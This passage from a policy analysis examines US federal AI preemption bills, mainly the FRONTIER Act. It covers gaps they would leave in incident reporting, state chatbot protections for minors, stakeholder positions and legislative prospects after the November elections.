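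On catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act is in some ways stronger than the state laws it would displace. Stolen model weights and loss of control would count as critical safety incidents even if nobody had been hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill also adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the listed pathways to catastrophe. That could cover Dean Ball's $5 trillion cyberattack even if a person directed the model throughout, a case that SB 53's wording on cyberattacks would not cover.

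But the preemption clause creates at least three gaps.

The first is in time, because preemption would begin as soon as the bill became law, while large developers would have a year to publish their first safety plans. During that year, California couldn't enforce its duty to publish a plan, and the national duty wouldn't apply yet. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes a similar point about the bill's outside assessors, expecting the market for them to take years to develop. Congress could easily fix this by displacing each state duty only when the matching national duty begins.

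Incident reporting creates the second gap. The clauses on disclosure and audits are tied to catastrophic risk, but the clause on incident reports covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and its examples include a "material failure of a safety mitigation". In the earlier example of a model that gave thousands of hospitals wrong drug doses and killed 200 patients, the FRONTIER Act would not require the developer to report the error, because it isn't a listed kind of incident. A state law requiring developers to report such errors might be invalid. Hospitals would still have to report deaths under general state laws, but the developer, who could see the pattern across all the hospitals, might not have to tell anyone. ARI warns that courts could apply the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers, and the wording supports that concern.

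The third gap concerns smaller developers. The FRONTIER Act's duties apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but its preemption clause covers anyone who builds an AI model. A state could argue that its disclosure and audit rules for smaller models survive, because the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model. That argument doesn't work for incident reports. If a small company's biology model helped somebody make a pathogen, the company might not have to report it under either national law or any state law written for AI developers.

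This gap would probably widen. A new official in the Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If dangerous capabilities become cheaper as quickly as Ball expects, more and more of the companies that have them will fall below the thresholds.

The bill also makes an exception to the principle in *Silkwood*. Victims of a catastrophe could still sue the developer, but the licensed assessor that had examined its model would be immune unless the victims proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without this immunity, assessors worth a few million dollars might refuse to examine anything that could cause trillions of dollars of damage. But immune assessors have little to lose in court by being careless, so the threat of losing their licence has to provide nearly all their incentive to be careful.

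In a new summary in November, Trahan proposed switching to *floor preemption*, under which state laws that protect people more than the national law would remain in force and weaker ones would be overridden. The July version is closer to a *ceiling*, because states can't add to it in the three areas.

A floor would remove much of the second and third gaps, but somebody would have to decide which law is more protective. That is easy for deadlines. If the national deadline for reporting an incident were seven days, it would replace California's 15 days but not New York's 72 hours. It's harder if a state requires developers to publish safety tests that national law lets them redact. Publication helps outside researchers find mistakes, but it might also show attackers where a safeguard is weak. Trahan hasn't released the full text, so it isn't clear who would settle such questions.

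### A state law on chatbots and minors

Harm to minors is the hardest case for a narrow law, so it is a good test of what each proposal would leave to the states. Imagine a state law with three parts:

- Companies that run companion chatbots must check users' ages and interrupt conversations about self-harm.
- The developer of the underlying model must test, before release, how it responds to suicidal teenagers, and publish the results.
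- Families can sue a company that breaks either rule.

| Proposal | Rules for running the chatbot | Test before release | National child-safety rule instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework | Uncertain | Displaced | Yes |
| Great American AI Act draft | Stand | Probably displaced for three years | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Stand | Probably stands | No |
| Senate draft | Unknown | Unknown | None reported |
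| Anthropic's draft | Probably stand | Depends on unpublished wording | None reported |

Under the White House framework, states could keep enforcing "laws of general applicability", including "particular laws to protect children". A ban on child sexual abuse material is general, because it applies whether a person or a model made the image. A law written only for chatbots isn't general in the ordinary sense, though a court could decide that the phrase about children protects it. States would almost certainly lose the test before release, because they couldn't regulate AI development. Congress would add its own rules on self-harm and age checks, so children might still be protected, but the administration wants those rules to avoid "open-ended liability". Families could therefore end up with a weaker right to sue.

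**The Great American AI Act.** The draft did not preempt laws on the use of AI, and DLA Piper's *US Federal* concludes that state laws on companion chatbots would have remained largely unaffected. But it would have barred states from requiring the test before release for three years, because the test regulates how a developer builds a model. The draft had no protections for children, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. Obernolte's spokesperson said he wanted them in separate legislation. If that legislation had failed, no state or federal law would have required the test during those three years.

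American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* questions where development ends and deployment begins. The duty to interrupt conversations about self-harm looks like a rule about use. But a company might find that retraining the model is the most reliable way to comply, and could then argue that the state was regulating development. That argument is more tempting for a company that both trains the model and runs the chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

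The FRONTIER Act expressly lets states protect minors from harms from the use of AI systems, and mentions self-harm, age verification and parental controls. It also lets states regulate businesses that use AI, but only if the rules put no duties on developers about how they train, evaluate or release models. The exception for minors has no such condition, so the test before release and the families' right to sue should survive.

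The senators' bill would override some state AI law, but without a text, nobody outside the talks can say whether that includes laws on children. Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to focus on child safety legislation, so Congress might handle the two subjects in separate bills. Anthropic's draft bill would override state rules on public risk disclosures, outside audits and critical incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Age checks fall outside these categories, but a duty to publish the results of a self-harm test could count as a risk disclosure unless the clause is limited to catastrophic risks.

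The three House and Anthropic proposals are usually described as bills about catastrophic risk, but one would have stopped a state from requiring a test for suicidal teenagers, while another probably wouldn't. The definition of catastrophic risk doesn't show which proposal would block such a requirement, so a legislator has to read the preemption clause separately.

### What states, companies and advocates want

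Most parties to the debate now accept that the federal government should lead on catastrophic risk. On 22 November, the bipartisan National Governors Association asked Congress to oversee risks of national and international scope and to leave states room to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

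Fiefia divides the powers more specifically, giving Congress the catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leaving fraud, deepfakes and child safety to the states. He argued that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to follow. The FRONTIER Act supports his argument, since it borrows heavily from California's definition of catastrophic risk.

Companies mainly want one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, told the same panel that the country needs a harmonised approach and that preemption isn't an objective in itself. He pointed out that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information they could use to do so. He thinks such conflicts would hurt small businesses most and lead some services to withdraw from difficult states.

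CCIA's chief economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He assumes preemption would speed up AI adoption, and about $561 billion of the total is the resulting extra tax revenue. States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025 alone, and very few concern catastrophic risk. Even if the estimate were right for preemption in general, it would be a poor guide to the savings from a bill aimed mainly at three frontier laws.

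Consumer advocates would start from the strictest state rules. Alan Butler, EPIC's president, wants Congress to identify the best state protections and match them nationally, and to let courts resolve any direct conflicts. Under his approach, a good national law would make most state rules unnecessary without forbidding them. Companies would still risk facing stricter state rules later, which Schruers wants to avoid.

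The safety groups ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI both want national rules on frontier models, but they opposed the June draft because it would preempt state laws. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called the draft's preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control, even though he opposed it. Both groups seem to doubt that Congress would update national rules in time, and they want states to be able to act if it doesn't.

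Opponents of preemption also cite polls. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, found that 56 percent of people in Obernolte's district and 63 percent in Trahan's opposed their representative's efforts to weaken state AI laws, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. This is weak evidence, because few people would tell a pollster they want to "weaken" a law meant to prevent catastrophes.

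### Problems with a simple split

Fiefia's division is attractive because it assigns each kind of harm to a government willing to deal with it, but whether a harm crosses state lines is a poor test for separating the two kinds. Voice-clone fraud can involve a criminal abroad, a victim in Utah and a software company in New York, and a single state can do little about the criminal. Congress has also already passed a law on deepfakes, the Take It Down Act.

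It would be more practical to ask whether a company can comply with a state's rule in that state alone. A chatbot operator can check ages only in Utah, but a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state, so one large state's rule about training can become the rule for everybody. This is the best argument for leaving model development to Congress, and the White House relies on a version of it when it calls AI development inherently interstate.

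However, some broad social harms also start in the model. For example, a model may be biased against women's job applications, and only its developer can correct that for every customer at once. If Congress reserves all regulation of model development for itself and then legislates only on catastrophe, nobody can require the developer to correct the bias.

The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this because it preempts state law by subject as well as by activity. A state test for bias isn't about catastrophic risk, so the ban on new obligations shouldn't apply to it. Developers could still argue that Congress meant to protect them from such tests, because the exception for civil rights law covers only rules that put no duties on how developers train, evaluate or release models. That exception wasn't written to expand the ban, but a company facing 50 different bias tests would probably make this argument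 in court. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill confirming that states may regulate developers on subjects other than catastrophic risk.

If Congress also wants to avoid 50 different state bias tests, it can write a single national one, but its law would then no longer be narrow.

### After the November elections

The FRONTIER Act has been in committee since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will expire when the current Congress ends in January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a very different House. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November.

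Even with those large majorities, Democrats need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, they would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House to override him. The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on AI companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and its own framework would preempt far more than the FRONTIER Act does. A compromise could therefore trade stronger national duties for broader preemption. That would improve protection against catastrophic risks but weaken it against most other harms, unless the national duties also covered more of those harms.

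The new Congress will have plenty of other bills to choose from. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several that go further than the FRONTIER Act:

- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until Congress had created a federal agency to guard against its risks.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
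- The Human Control Over AI Act, which Representative Ro Khanna plans to introduce, would prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards were in place.

Other proposals deal with workers, civil rights and data centres. They may get more attention than the frontier bills, because 56 percent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

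Until Congress acts, the main national commitment is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. Each company promised controls, audits and a board committee on safety. Because the accord isn't a law, the government can't enforce it or use it to block a model, and the accord can't displace state law. States might be able to enforce some of its promises, though. If a company advertised its audits and then didn't carry them out, a state attorney general could try to sue under ordinary consumer protection law, which nearly every preemption proposal would leave in place.

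States may also move faster than Congress. Democrats flipped six governorships in November and took full control of six more state governments, and many of their candidates had promised action on data centres and digital surveillance. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah. The more of these laws states pass before Congress acts, the more a national ceiling would override, and the harder it would be to pass one.
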